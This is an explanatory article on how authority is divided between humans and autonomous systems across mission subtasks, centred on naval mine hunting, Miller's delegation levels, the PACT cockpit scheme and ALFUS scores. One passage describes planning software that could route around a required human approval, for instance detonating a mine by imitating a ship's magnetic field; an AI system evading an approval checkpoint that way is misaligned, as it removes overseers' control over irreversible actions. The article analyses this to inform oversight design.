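# Dividing decision authority across the subtasks of an autonomous mission, and requiring human authorisation of critical steps

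## What does it mean for a system to decide some steps alone and not others?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses how to pursue a goal that people have set. Examples include robot submarines, drones, self-driving cars and some computer programs. Designers usually let the system make some decisions by itself and reserve others for a person, and a single job can include both kinds.

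Naval mine hunting is the standard example. The aim is to make a stretch of sea safe, such as a shipping channel, by finding the mines in it one at a time and disposing of them. The work has five steps:

1. Search: a vehicle runs back and forth over the area with its sonar on.
2. Detect: something in the sonar picture stands out from the seabed.
3. Classify: the operator or the software judges whether the object looks like a mine.
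4. Identify: a closer look, usually with a camera, settles whether it really is a mine, and of what type.
5. Neutralise: a diver or a vehicle destroys the mine or makes it harmless.

The middle steps are difficult. The National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) explains that an enemy can lay dummies or empty barrels among the mines, and the clearing force then has to hunt and classify every one of them. Commander Herman Lammers, director of NATO's mine warfare centre in Ostend, said in Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* that crews can classify a mine buried under the seabed but cannot identify it. A person or the system may therefore have to decide what to do about an object that looks like a mine without being able to confirm that it is one.

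A vehicle might plan its own route and sort its own sonar contacts, then wait for an officer's permission before it sets off a charge. Such a vehicle is autonomous in searching but not in neutralising. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) defines autonomy, in *Building Blocks for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), as the characteristic of a system that uses AI to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions. The vehicle meets this definition, which doesn't specify which decisions a system must make itself, or how many. According to *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024), a review of underwater robots, even vehicles labelled "fully autonomous" rely on human operators to plan the mission, monitor it and intervene. The operator can typically start or abort the mission, ask for a status report, or step in at a critical moment.

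Engineers have tried to give such mixtures an overall score, with odd results. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) compares three measures of autonomy on underwater vehicles in fully autonomous, semi-automated and human-operated scenarios. One measure, MAP, rated the human-operated vehicle highest for functionality, although in practice the fully autonomous one can cover a wider range of missions. Scores for single functions are easier to interpret. The review lists a 9 for detecting and tracking other vehicles, an 8 for continuously evaluating and replanning the mission, and a 6 for onboard collision avoidance. An average of these scores would not show whether the vehicle is allowed to destroy a target.

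### Missions, subtasks and critical steps

The mission is the whole job, in this case clearing the channel. A subtask is a part of the mission with its own goal, such as classifying one sonar contact, and it may have subtasks of its own. Breaking a mission down level by level is called hierarchical decomposition, and it produces a tree.

The software of the underwater vehicle in *Guidance of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle in Special Situations* (2017) uses a tree of this kind. The vehicle's mission plan is a sequence of complex manoeuvres, such as Track, Meander and GPS Update. One module converts each of these into basic manoeuvres, simple geometric shapes that the vehicle can follow. The paper compares the hierarchy to how a submarine's crew organises its work. The US standards institute NIST similarly describes hierarchical control as an arrangement in which each unit receives goals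 and priorities from above, makes its own decisions and plans, directs the units below it and reports its status upwards.

That vehicle's planning module is able to restructure the mission if hardware fails, energy runs short or navigation becomes too inaccurate, but it is permitted to do so only after a separate module, Mission Control, enables it to. A person can take Mission Control's place in the tree.

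A critical step is a subtask whose wrong execution would cause grave or irreversible harm. In mine hunting, neutralisation is clearly critical because nobody can undo an explosion. A badly planned search route mostly wastes time, since the vehicle can repeat the search if someone notices the gap. Classification is less clear. If the software classifies a real mine as a rock, the error causes no immediate harm, but a ship may hit the mine a week later. To judge how critical a subtask is, a designer therefore also has to consider what other people and machines will do with the result.

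### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Talk of autonomy tends to run together four properties that a person or a machine may have in relation to a step.

Ability means having the skill and resources to do a step well, including the sensors, battery charge and time. Decision authority is permission to settle a choice and have the system act on it. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as having enough influence on a situation that it develops, or stays, in the way the controlling party prefers. Physical control is narrower and refers only to whose hands or motors move the thing. Responsibility means having to answer for the result.

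Flemisch and colleagues discuss a drunk driver who causes a crash, a case that shows how control, ability, authority and responsibility can be separated. The driver had physical control of the car but not the ability to drive it, being too drunk to perceive the road properly or steer. The driver also had no legal authority to be at the wheel, but was still responsible, having chosen to drink knowing that a drive would follow. The chapter draws a parallel with AI-based systems, where people can be answerable for an outcome they could no longer change when it happened, because of what they did or failed to do beforehand. An officer who sends a mine-hunting vehicle out of contact is in a comparable position.

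A system's ability to do a step well is different from its authority to decide that step alone, though people easily confuse the two. If a system cannot do a step well, that is a good reason to withhold the authority, but a system that can do it well need not be given the authority. Software might distinguish mines from barrels better than a tired sonar operator does, and a navy might still reserve the decision to destroy a mine for an officer, because it wants someone to answer for the explosion or because the officer may know about a friendly diver in the water. Testing the software's accuracy will not show whether such reasons are good.

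### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe how a person is involved in a step. The "loop" in each is the cycle of perceiving a situation, choosing an action and carrying it out.

A person is in the loop when the system must not take a step until that person approves it. This explicit prior approval is called human authorisation. A person is on the loop when the system will take the step unless the person stops it, and the power to stop it is called a veto. A person is out of the loop when the system acts without waiting for approval or a veto, although people may still have set its goal and limits, and may read a report afterwards.

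The difference between approving and vetoing comes down to what silence means. Suppose that the vehicle announces that it is ready to detonate, and the operator has left the console. With a person in the loop, nothing explodes. With a person on the loop, the charge goes off on schedule. (Whatever the system does when no answer comes is its default action.)

A veto also needs a working communication channel, without which a person who is nominally on the loop may be unable to intervene. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so a submerged vehicle without a cable usually has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. At three kilometres, the vehicle's message takes two seconds to reach the ship and the veto takes another two to come back, not counting the time the person needs to decide. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* identifies the lack of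 real-time power and data transfer as an obstacle to supervising such vehicles at all.

All three phrases apply to a step, so calling a whole vehicle "human in the loop" leaves out how authority varies between its steps. The same mine hunter can have a person out of the loop for its route, on the loop for its choice of which contacts to revisit, and in the loop for detonation. Existing civilian systems also mix permissions. In a pipeline inspection system that the same review describes, the vehicle finds possible cracks with a camera, a laser and an echosounder. It sends the scans to an operator, who either asks for a closer examination or lets the mission continue.

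### From ten levels to four stages

The best-known attempt to put these relationships in order comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that extends a person's reach to places too deep or dangerous to go. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over part of the work, and the report examined how the operator's job changes with the degree of automation, both in searching and in recovering and handling objects.

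Their scale of ten levels of automation stayed in use longer than the machines it was meant for. The table below gives roughly the version that later writers usually quote. The right-hand column adds the loop terms, which fit only approximately.

| Level | What the computer does | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything | in the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | in the loop |
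| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | in the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | in the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | in the loop |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | on the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | out of the loop |
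| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | out of the loop |

The levels on this scale differ in kind. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees. Between levels 5 and 6, the person's silence changes from blocking the action to allowing it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told after the system acts, which can't undo an explosion but may make a good deal of difference to how the next object is handled.

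The more serious gap is that the scale leaves out the content of the job. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, points out that Sheridan's levels describe the authority relationship between the human and the automation but reveal little about what each is doing. "Level 7" could describe a vehicle that chooses and reports its own depth, or one that chooses and reports its own targets.

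*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) fills part of this gap by splitting any function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. To classify a sonar contact, for example, the vehicle might gather the sonar images by itself (high), and the software might score each contact for its likeness to a mine (high). An operator then decides which contacts deserve a second look (low), and the vehicle steers back to them unaided (high). This combination cannot be described by a single number on the ten-level scale. Applying the four stages to each of the five steps of mine hunting gives twenty levels to set instead of one.

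*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with such a split. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulation with three subtasks: tracking, monitoring and targeting. The computer helped only with targeting. Under full automation, it located the target, identified it and released the weapon without input from the pilot. Under partial automation, it located and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Both conditions automated the gathering and analysis of information, but they differed in who made the decision to fire.

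The pilots did the tracking manually in every condition, but how well they did it depended on how much authority the computer had over targeting. Tracking error was highest when the pilots also did the targeting by hand, and it differed between partial and full automation. Twelve pilots in a simulator are a small sample, but the result fits the reason Parasuraman and colleagues gave for choosing levels of automation with care, which is that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

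The four stages also have a weak point, at the border between analysing and deciding. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* describes an anomaly detector that saves scarce bandwidth by letting an underwater vehicle transmit only the unusual data to its operator. Because the operator can't judge the data left behind, the machine in effect makes the decision, as well as the analysis, for every object the detector passes over. In mine hunting, such a filter would determine which objects an officer could rule on.

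Miller objects that four stages are too coarse. He would have a designer write that the automation decides how to direct and configure the sensors and reports those decisions to the operator, rather than call the automation of information-gathering "high". This description names a particular task and permission, and Miller's scheme attaches the permission to the task's place in the mission's tree.

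## How is authority assigned to each part of a mission?

In Miller's scheme, a supervisor delegates by giving a machine a task and some resources, with some authority to decide how to do the task and use the resources. The supervisor can therefore make the machine more autonomous by giving it a broader task, checking its decisions less, or letting it use more resources.

Miller illustrates the three dimensions of autonomy with a business trip. The level of abstraction is how broadly the task is defined. An assistant told only "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more autonomy than one whose boss also names the booking website and asks for a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The level of authority is higher for an assistant who can hand over the tickets than for one who must clear each booking with the boss. The level of aggregation is how much of the available money or equipment the subordinate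 controls. An assistant who can commit $5,000 of the company's credit has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100.

The three can vary separately. A navy might give a mine-hunting vehicle a broad task, such as clearing a whole channel, but require it to submit every decision to an officer.

### Seven levels of authority

Miller's scale of authority has seven levels. The right-hand column follows from his definitions.

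| Level | What the subordinate may do | If the supervisor says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan the task and carry it out, with no duty to report | The task goes ahead |
| Inform | The same, but it must report what it decided and did | The task goes ahead |
| Override | Plan and act while keeping the supervisor informed; the supervisor can step in and change any of it | The task goes ahead |
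| Approval | Plan the task and submit one or more plans, then carry out the one the supervisor approves | The task waits |
| Recommend | Suggest courses of action; the supervisor picks one and decides who will carry it out | The task waits |
| Monitor | Watch the supervisor plan and act, and offer criticism or improvements | The subordinate does nothing |
| None | Take no part | The subordinate does nothing |

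Override and Approval are adjacent on the scale, but if the supervisor doesn't respond, the subordinate acts under Override and does not act under Approval. Levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan's ten-level scale differ in the same way. Miller is wary of Override because the two sides may have to agree on how long the subordinate waits for an objection, and even then the supervisor may react too late or destabilise the system by intervening halfway through.

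Approval and Recommend are easier to confuse because in both, the subordinate machine proposes a plan and the supervisor decides on it. Under Approval the machine then carries out the plan, while under Recommend the supervisor can choose to do it by hand.

### The "Overfly target" tree

Miller applies the levels to a small reconnaissance mission, in which a drone has to fly close enough to a target to photograph it. He gives each of the four subtasks a different level:

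- Overfly Target
  - Achieve Airborne: Approval
  - Fly-to-Target: Full
    - Fly-to-Waypoint, repeated as often as necessary
  - Photograph Target: Recommend
  - Destage (bring the flight to a close): Inform

In outline, the software would pick a drone, work out how to get it into the air and submit the plan. Once the supervisor approved, the drone would take off, choose its own route and fly it without reporting. Over the target, the software would suggest ways to take the pictures, and the supervisor would choose among them and decide who would operate the camera. The drone would then finish the flight unaided and report what it had done.

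The mission therefore stops twice for a person's approval. Waiting on the runway only delays the drone, but waiting over the target also burns fuel and may leave it in view of the enemy.

Authority levels also apply to equipment. In Miller's example, the software might have Full authority over a drone that belongs to its own company of soldiers but only Approval authority over one that belongs to the battalion. If the company's drone broke down, the software would need an extra permission to make the same flight with the battalion's drone.

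### How authority passes down the tree

The logic comes to four rules. Miller states the first two, and the others follow from his definitions.

1. Every task in the tree has a level of authority.
2. A subtask has the same level as its parent unless someone sets a different one.
3. A step can go ahead without a person only if its level is Full, Inform or Override, and the same is true of every resource it uses.
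4. The mission can run without a person only if every required step meets that condition.

If even one step is set to Approval, the whole mission depends on a person, however much freedom the machine has elsewhere. The label at the top of the tree can therefore be misleading. If someone labelled Overfly Target "Full" but left Photograph Target at Recommend, the drone would still have to wait over the target.

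Miller adds two kinds of default, based on policy and feasibility, that override the level a task would inherit from its parent. If the rules of engagement say that a human operator must always approve the release of weapons, then any task that involves releasing a weapon gets Approval at most, even if its parent has Full. Some systems give people no way to inspect individual flight-control commands, so the machine has to handle those commands at Full or Inform. The two defaults would conflict if policy required approval for a step that happens too fast for anyone to approve. Changing the level would not resolve the conflict, so the designer would have to slow the step down, move the approval to an earlier step or leave the task out.

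The inheritance rule is ambiguous about whether approving a task also approves the steps within it. If an officer sets Overfly Target to Approval and leaves everything below it alone, the rule, read literally, requires the drone to request approval again at every waypoint, which nobody would want. It is more sensible for the officer to approve the whole plan once, including all its steps. But then an officer who approves "clear the channel" in the morning has also approved every detonation that day, before anyone has seen a picture of a mine. Both readings fit Miller's definition of Approval, which requires the subordinate to submit a plan and wait. A designer who wants an officer to look at each mine has to set the level on the detonation itself and specify that the approval must come after the identification.

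### When there is more than one way to do it

Most goals can be reached in several ways. For Achieve Airborne, Miller mentions having a drone take off or requisitioning one that is already flying. If taking off requires approval but requisitioning doesn't, the software can complete the subtask without asking anyone whenever a suitable drone is in the air.

The fourth rule therefore needs refining. A task made up of several steps needs a person if any step does, but a task with several alternative methods needs one only if every workable method does. Applying these two tests from the bottom of the tree upwards shows whether the whole mission can run unattended. The answer can change during the mission. For example, if the only airborne drone runs low on fuel, taking off becomes the only method left.

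This can unintentionally let the machine bypass the person. Planning software that looks for the fastest plan will count waiting for an officer as a delay, and will tend to pick a method that avoids it. Sometimes the result is good, for example if the software moves a shipping route away from a suspected mine instead of asking to blow it up. The result is bad if the other method has the same consequences as the one that needs approval. Suppose a navy requires approval for "firing the disposal charge", but the vehicle can also set off a mine by imitating a ship's magnetic field. The vehicle could then explode the mine without approval and without breaking the rule.

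Miller's default for weapons is less vulnerable to this because it applies to any task that involves releasing a weapon, whatever the task's name or position in the tree. It still depends on someone correctly identifying those tasks.

A supervisor can also restrict the choice of method directly. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five things a supervisor can give the machine: a goal, a plan, a list of things to avoid, a list of things to include, and a policy that ranks outcomes by how good they are. These leave the machine very different amounts of choice. A machine given a goal should achieve it by any available means or report that it can't, while one given a plan should follow it whatever the outcome. An instruction such as "do not use this type of munition" rules out certain methods and leaves the rest open.

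Miller's Playbook software puts some of this into practice. It is named after a sports team's book of plays, which lets a coach call a complicated manoeuvre with a word or two. The operator and the planning software share a model of the tasks, and the operator specifies as much of the plan as they like and leaves the rest to the software. In a prototype for unmanned combat aircraft, an operator who chose "Airfield Denial" had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The prototype accepted plans and required elements but not prohibitions, though Miller thought adding them would be a modest change. The gap is important for reserved steps, because an instruction not to do a task a certain way without asking is a kind of prohibition.

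Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested this style of interface with people supervising several robots in a game called RoboFlag. As the title suggests, the interface improved system performance. This supports letting supervisors choose how much detail to specify, but it doesn't show which steps they should keep for themselves.

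Miller (2014) points out in *Trust and Delegation* that no list of prohibitions will be complete. In American football's "Hail Mary" play, several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. They can do this in endless ways, but the captain never has to tell them not to shoot the other team, even though that might work, because everyone already knows it. Miller calls this unspoken background of rules and priorities a "backplane", and proposes that a plan that violates it should trigger a check with the supervisor. For instance, a drone whose orders would leave it without enough fuel to get home should alert the supervisor before it sets off. This would add requests for approval that nobody had marked on the tree. Miller acknowledges that encoding such common sense in a machine is a very old and difficult problem. His partial examples are the fail-safes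 in nuclear plants and drones that return to a set point when they lose their control signal.

### PACT: contracts between a pilot and a cockpit

The British PACT scheme (pilot authorisation and control of tasks) covers authority that changes in mid-flight, which Miller's example leaves out. Taylor, Brown and Dickson described it in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* at a symposium in 2002. PACT came out of the UK Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project, which looked for ways to help overloaded fast-jet pilots. It has six levels. The last column gives the nearest of Miller's levels, though the match is loose.

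| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does | Nearest Miller level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Automatic | Acts by itself | Can interrupt | Override |
| 4, Direct Support | Announces an action and takes it unless the pilot revokes it | Can revoke | Override |
| 3, In Support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Accepts the advice and authorises the action | Approval |
| 2, Advisory | Advises | Accepts the advice and acts | Recommend |
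| 1, At Call | Advises only when asked | Does the task | Recommend, on request |
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Does the task | None |

The designers named the middle levels after the army's terms for kinds of support between units, which they expected military users to find familiar. They kept the number of levels small so that the set would be easy to understand and control.

A pilot makes a "contract" with the computer for each task or group of tasks. The pilot can rely on preferred defaults for the levels of authority, choose them while planning the flight, or change them in the air by voice, touch screen or buttons on the controls. The pilot can also agree in advance on rules under which the computer changes the level itself.

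Releasing chaff, a cloud of material that confuses enemy radar, is one task governed by such a rule. In the demonstration, its default level was 5, so the computer would release chaff without asking. Under certain conditions, such as having less than 30% of the chaff left, the contract allowed the level to fall to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The level therefore depended on the circumstances as well as the task, and the pilot could look up the conditions in the stored contract.

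Contracts can also move authority towards the machine. The designers wanted to help pilots with spatial disorientation, a false sense of which way the aircraft is pointing or moving. It played a part in 20.2% of the US Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000 and killed 60 people. Earlier proposals would have let a computer take over from an incapacitated pilot, but Taylor and colleagues report that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". Under PACT, the pilot agrees to the takeover beforehand. Sensors track the pilot's brain activity, heart rate and gaze, while other software follows the aircraft and the mission plan. If the combined data indicate that the pilot knows about the disorientation but can't overcome it, the recovery of the aircraft rises from level 3 to level 4, where the computer flies the recovery unless the pilot stops it.

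The hardest case is a pilot who is disoriented and doesn't know it. Here the proposed rule raises the system that prevents collisions with the ground only from level 2 to level 3, where it still needs the pilot's authorisation. The pilot may not give it, believing that nothing is wrong. Taylor and colleagues rely on warnings such as "Pull up" to make the pilot aware in time. They prefer to keep the pilot in control because automation can lead pilots to trust it too much and lose their skills. The project had demonstrated its cockpit aids in a scenario with a sudden threat, but the evidence for using them against disorientation was only an analysis and a storyboard.

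### What an average hides

Miller and PACT record permissions task by task. ALFUS, a framework from a working group sponsored by the US standards institute NIST, starts the same way but then combines the parts into scores. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the results of 17 workshops. The framework rates an unmanned system on three axes: the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from people. The group wanted all three because independence alone is not enough to judge how autonomous a system is; a washing machine, for example, needs no help during a cycle, but few people would call it highly autonomous.

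Each axis has its own metrics. Those for human independence include the share of mission time that operators spend intervening, the share of the plan that people make beforehand, and the operator's workload. To score a mission, an evaluator breaks it into a tree of subtasks, rates the lowest-level ones on each metric, and takes a weighted average of the ratings to score each subtask. The evaluator then averages the subtasks' scores to score their parent task, and repeats this up the tree until the whole mission has a score.

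In the framework's own illustration, a subtask called Move_to_Standoff_Position scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. The calculation is:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The formula divides by the number of metrics. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give about 7.1. With this formula, a subtask with two perfect 10s would score 11. The group had left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

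Three imaginary mine-hunting vehicles illustrate a more basic problem. The scores below are invented, but they follow the framework's reference levels for human independence, where 4 means that a human approves decisions and 7 means that the system informs humans.

| Subtask | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Detect | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Classify | 9 | 9 | 8 |
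| Identify | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Neutralise | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Minimum | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Vehicle A requests human approval before it destroys a mine. Vehicle B requests approval before it starts searching, then destroys mines without further approval. Vehicle C never requests approval. All three have an average of 8, but a navy that wanted an officer to approve the destruction of each mine could use only Vehicle A.

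Taking the minimum is an improvement, because it shows that A and B each need a person at some step. Huang and colleagues say that a minimum may sometimes suit better than an average, as when poor perception limits everything else a system can do. But the minimum doesn't show which step needs the person, so A and B get the same score. Giving neutralisation five times the weight of the other steps would give scores of about 6.2 for A and 8.4 for B. The framework allows such weights in principle, but the group had no guidelines for them yet and was giving every task a weight of one.

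Measuring the time people spend intervening can hide a step reserved for a human even more thoroughly. If an officer takes one minute to approve a detonation during a ten-hour mission, the approval takes up about 0.17% of the mission time. That figure fits well with the framework's description of its highest level of independence as "approaching zero human interaction", even though the mission can't finish without the officer.

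The working group considered averaging the three axes into one index but called the result "over-simplified". It also asked whether a system that scored 5 on every axis was comparable to one that scored 2, 5 and 8, since both add up to 15, but left the question for later. The Draper score, one of the measures compared in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, has a similar weakness. Its plots for a human-operated, a semi-autonomous and a fully autonomous underwater vehicle were identical, because the score measures what a system can do, regardless of whether a person or a computer does it.

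### The case against levels

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and concluded that the levels were of little help to designers and even counter-productive.

One of the board's objections was that levels suggest a vehicle operates at a single level for a whole mission. As the three imaginary vehicles illustrate, some functions may need a person in the loop while the computer handles others. The board also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. Military programmes had treated moving up Sheridan's scale as a goal, although he had meant the scale as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer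 interact at a given time. According to the board, this led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings.

It proposed instead that designers ask which decisions the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander each make, how the division of work changes between the start, the main part and the end of a mission, and what side effects the design might have. For example, a system tuned to perform perfectly in expected situations may perform badly in unexpected ones.

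Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Miller's scheme, which doesn't require a single level for the whole vehicle. The complaint that levels stay fixed doesn't apply to PACT either, because its contracts change with the situation. The worry about neglecting the operator is harder to dismiss, because writing "Approval" beside a step doesn't show whether the officer will have a clear picture, enough time or a working radio link. But the board's framework still needs terms like "approval" and "override", because designers who decide that the commander and the computer share a decision must also specify what happens when the commander doesn't respond.

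### What people choose when nobody assigns the levels

*Towards Natural Language Environment* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were free to work out how to divide authority as they went. The researchers wanted to know how a household might work with several robots that understand speech as well as people do. Such robots weren't available, so people played them. The researchers recruited 52 participants aged 18 to 34 from their college and put them into a virtual-reality apartment in 13 groups of four. In each group, one person played the human, two played robots with an arm, and one played a vacuum-cleaning robot. They had about 20 minutes to tidy up and could talk freely. Only the human could move the sofa or reach the high shelf.

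The researchers then classified how independently each robot had worked on each subtask. "Full" meant that it worked alone, "semi" that it sought information or physical help, and "teleoperation" that it followed someone else's lead. These are the counts for the two robots with arms:

| Subtask | Full | Semi | Teleoperation | Share full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put dirty dishes in the sink | 13 | 0 | 1 | 93% |
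| Collect toys | 15 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Arrange furniture | 29 | 3 | 4 | 81% |
| Dispose of trash | 14 | 5 | 2 | 67% |
| Wipe surfaces | 11 | 6 | 6 | 48% |
| Put clean dishes on the shelf | 5 | 4 | 2 | 45% |

The same player could thus be independent in one subtask and dependent in the next, mostly for practical reasons. Robots asked about trash because it wasn't always obvious what was trash, and they needed help with the clean dishes because they couldn't reach the shelf. When two robots wiped a table together, one often led, spraying or wiping while the other followed.

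These figures measure ability and teamwork more than permission. No supervisor had told the robots what they could do alone, and a mistake could at worst leave a virtual flat untidy. The results therefore don't show that people would assign authority the same way if a mistake could kill someone.

The interviews address permission more directly. Several participants wanted robots to do routine chores unsupervised but to ask about unfamiliar ones. Some were cautious about robots handling delicate objects or moving things people were still using, and many wanted a robot to start with limited freedom and earn more. A few wanted to keep robots out of certain rooms or away from certain belongings, which in Miller's terms is a limit on resources, not tasks.

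Most participants said they wanted to be in charge, but in the recordings robots led more of the conversations about who should do what, averaging 5.3 per session against 4.2 for the human. All five groups in which robots led most of these conversations finished the job, compared with one of the three in which the human led most of them. With so few groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who ask for control often mean high-level control of the task. One participant said "I don't care much about the nitty-gritty" and was happy to leave the details to the robots as long as he made the final decision.

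This approach is reasonable when the final decision is the important one, as it usually is in a household, but it works less well when a mission's critical step is a detail several levels down the task tree.

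## How are the steps of mine clearance divided between machine and operator?

The critical step in naval mine hunting is the explosion, a subtask that comes near the end of a long process of searching for objects and sorting them. Machines now do much of the searching and sorting, but in most systems that navies have publicly described, a person still fires the charge. That person decides only about objects that earlier steps have passed along, and someone must decide afterwards whether ships may use the water.

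### From the search to the all-clear

A search, or survey, begins when the crew gives a vehicle an area to cover and a time limit. The vehicle then steers itself along parallel tracks. If it misses a strip, any mine there stays in place unless someone notices the gap.

Automatic target recognition software detects likely mines in the sonar images and scores them. Dugelay, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance*, point out that the software can miss a mine completely, or detect it but score it below the acceptance threshold. Whoever sets that threshold makes a decision about every object in the area before the vehicle has scanned any of them. Raising the threshold spares the operators from reviewing many rocks, but it also means some mines are never shown to them.

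The same object often appears in several images, so the software also has to merge its detections. In one illustration from Dugelay and colleagues, 13 detections reduce to six objects, four of them real targets and two false alarms. Merging also improves the estimate of each object's position, which matters for the later approval because a different vehicle may have to find the object again. If an officer approves the destruction of one object and the disposal vehicle arrives at its neighbour, the approval does not cover the object about to be destroyed.

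Classification usually combines software and an operator. Thales, a French defence company, sells a digital assistant called Mi-Map that analyses sonar data and is meant to reduce the operator's workload. In Naval News' *Thales is now pushing its Pathmaster unmanned MCM solution* (2021), Thales says Mi-Map met the French and British navies' requirement to detect and classify all the mines laid for trials. This is a vendor's account, and it omits how many harmless objects the software flagged. Testers also know how many mines they laid, so they can tell whether any were missed, which is harder in war.

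An operator who mistakes a rock for a mine causes one unnecessary visit, but if a mine is classed as a rock, it comes off the list of objects to visit and no later step is designed to put it back. For example, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Guerre des mines*, a minehunter's crew must use a vehicle with a camera to visually identify every sonar echo classed as a "possible mine". This rule protects against blowing up a rock, but it doesn't require a second look at anything the crew has classed as harmless.

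After a mine has been identified and detonated, the crew must check whether it is gone and whether the area is safe. Another look with a camera can usually confirm that the mine is gone, but the safety of the area depends on mines that nobody has found.

The table sets out the usual division of work. Individual systems differ, especially in classification.

| Step | What the machine does | What a person decides | What an error costs | Can it be undone? |
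|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Steers itself over the area; may adjust its own tracks | The area and the time available | The sonar misses a strip of seabed or sees it badly | Yes, if someone notices the gap |
| Detection | Marks and scores objects in the sonar images | What score counts as a detection | A false alarm costs time; a missed mine stays in the water | Yes, until a ship relies on the result |
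| Classification | Suggests which objects look like mines | Whether to accept the suggestion | A rock called a mine costs a visit; a mine called a rock stays in the water | Yes, until a ship relies on the result |
| Identification | Takes a camera or close-range sonar to the object | Whether it is a mine, and of what type | The crew destroys the wrong thing or leaves a live mine | Yes, until someone acts on it |
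| Neutralisation | Carries the charge and may fix it to the mine | Whether and when to fire | The blast harms people or property nearby | No, though the crew can repeat a failed attempt |
| Checking the result | Looks again; estimates the chance of missed mines | Whether to call the area safe | A ship hits a mine | The crew can withdraw the statement but not the damage |

Minesweeping doesn't fit this table, because a sweeping vessel passes over an area and sets off the mines there instead of hunting them one at a time. The UK's system, SWEEP, uses an uncrewed boat that can emit magnetic, electric and acoustic signals, according to *Autonomous Mine-Hunting Systems*, a page from DE&S, Britain's defence procurement agency. The Royal Navy (2025) announced that it had accepted SWEEP into service. It said that operators control the system remotely and that it is meant for sophisticated mines that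 sonar has trouble finding.

In a sweep, the mine's sensor sets off the explosion, and nobody classifies or identifies the mine beforehand. The officer who sends out the boat has in effect authorised every detonation in its path. A navy therefore can't apply a rule such as "an officer must approve the destruction of each identified mine" to sweeping. It has to decide separately which areas its crews may sweep and what they must check first.

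### Choosing the tasks and carrying them out

The NATO research centre at La Spezia in Italy, where Dugelay and colleagues worked, wanted several different vehicles to clear mines together. One of its vehicles, MUSCLE, surveys wide areas with a high-resolution sonar and detects and classifies objects. Another, Black CAT, returns to an object to gather more information with sonar and a camera. A third, BIONDO, identifies objects with an acoustic camera and simulates the behaviour of a disposal vehicle, without destroying anything.

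The centre's design divides the software into two layers. The upper layer breaks an objective for the whole squad into tasks and assigns each one to a vehicle with the right capabilities. The lower layer runs on each vehicle and carries out its assigned task. The upper layer doesn't depend on how a vehicle does its work, so navies can add older equipment or swap one search method for another without rebuilding the rest of the system.

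With this separation, a navy can choose when an officer approves the disposal of a mine. The upper layer could hold back every disposal task until the officer approves it. Or a vehicle could accept the task, travel to the mine and request approval from there. Requesting approval at the mine gives the officer up-to-date information, but it requires a working communication link to a vehicle underwater.

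Dugelay and colleagues describe allocating tasks by capability and don't discuss permission. The allocation software is designed to treat all tasks alike, and a separate "task dictionary" defines the kinds of task. Photographing a rock and blowing up a mine would go through the same process unless a designer marked one of them as needing approval. The framework can also run without a central computer, so the designer can't assume that every order passes through the officer's console. The centre's researchers call autonomy the mechanism by which human operators "can be displaced or altogether removed" from a mine-clearance mission.

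### Estimating what the search missed

To assess how many mines may remain after a search, the NATO centre uses a residual risk map. The map divides the search area into grid cells and gives each cell a probability that the recognition software would have missed a mine there.

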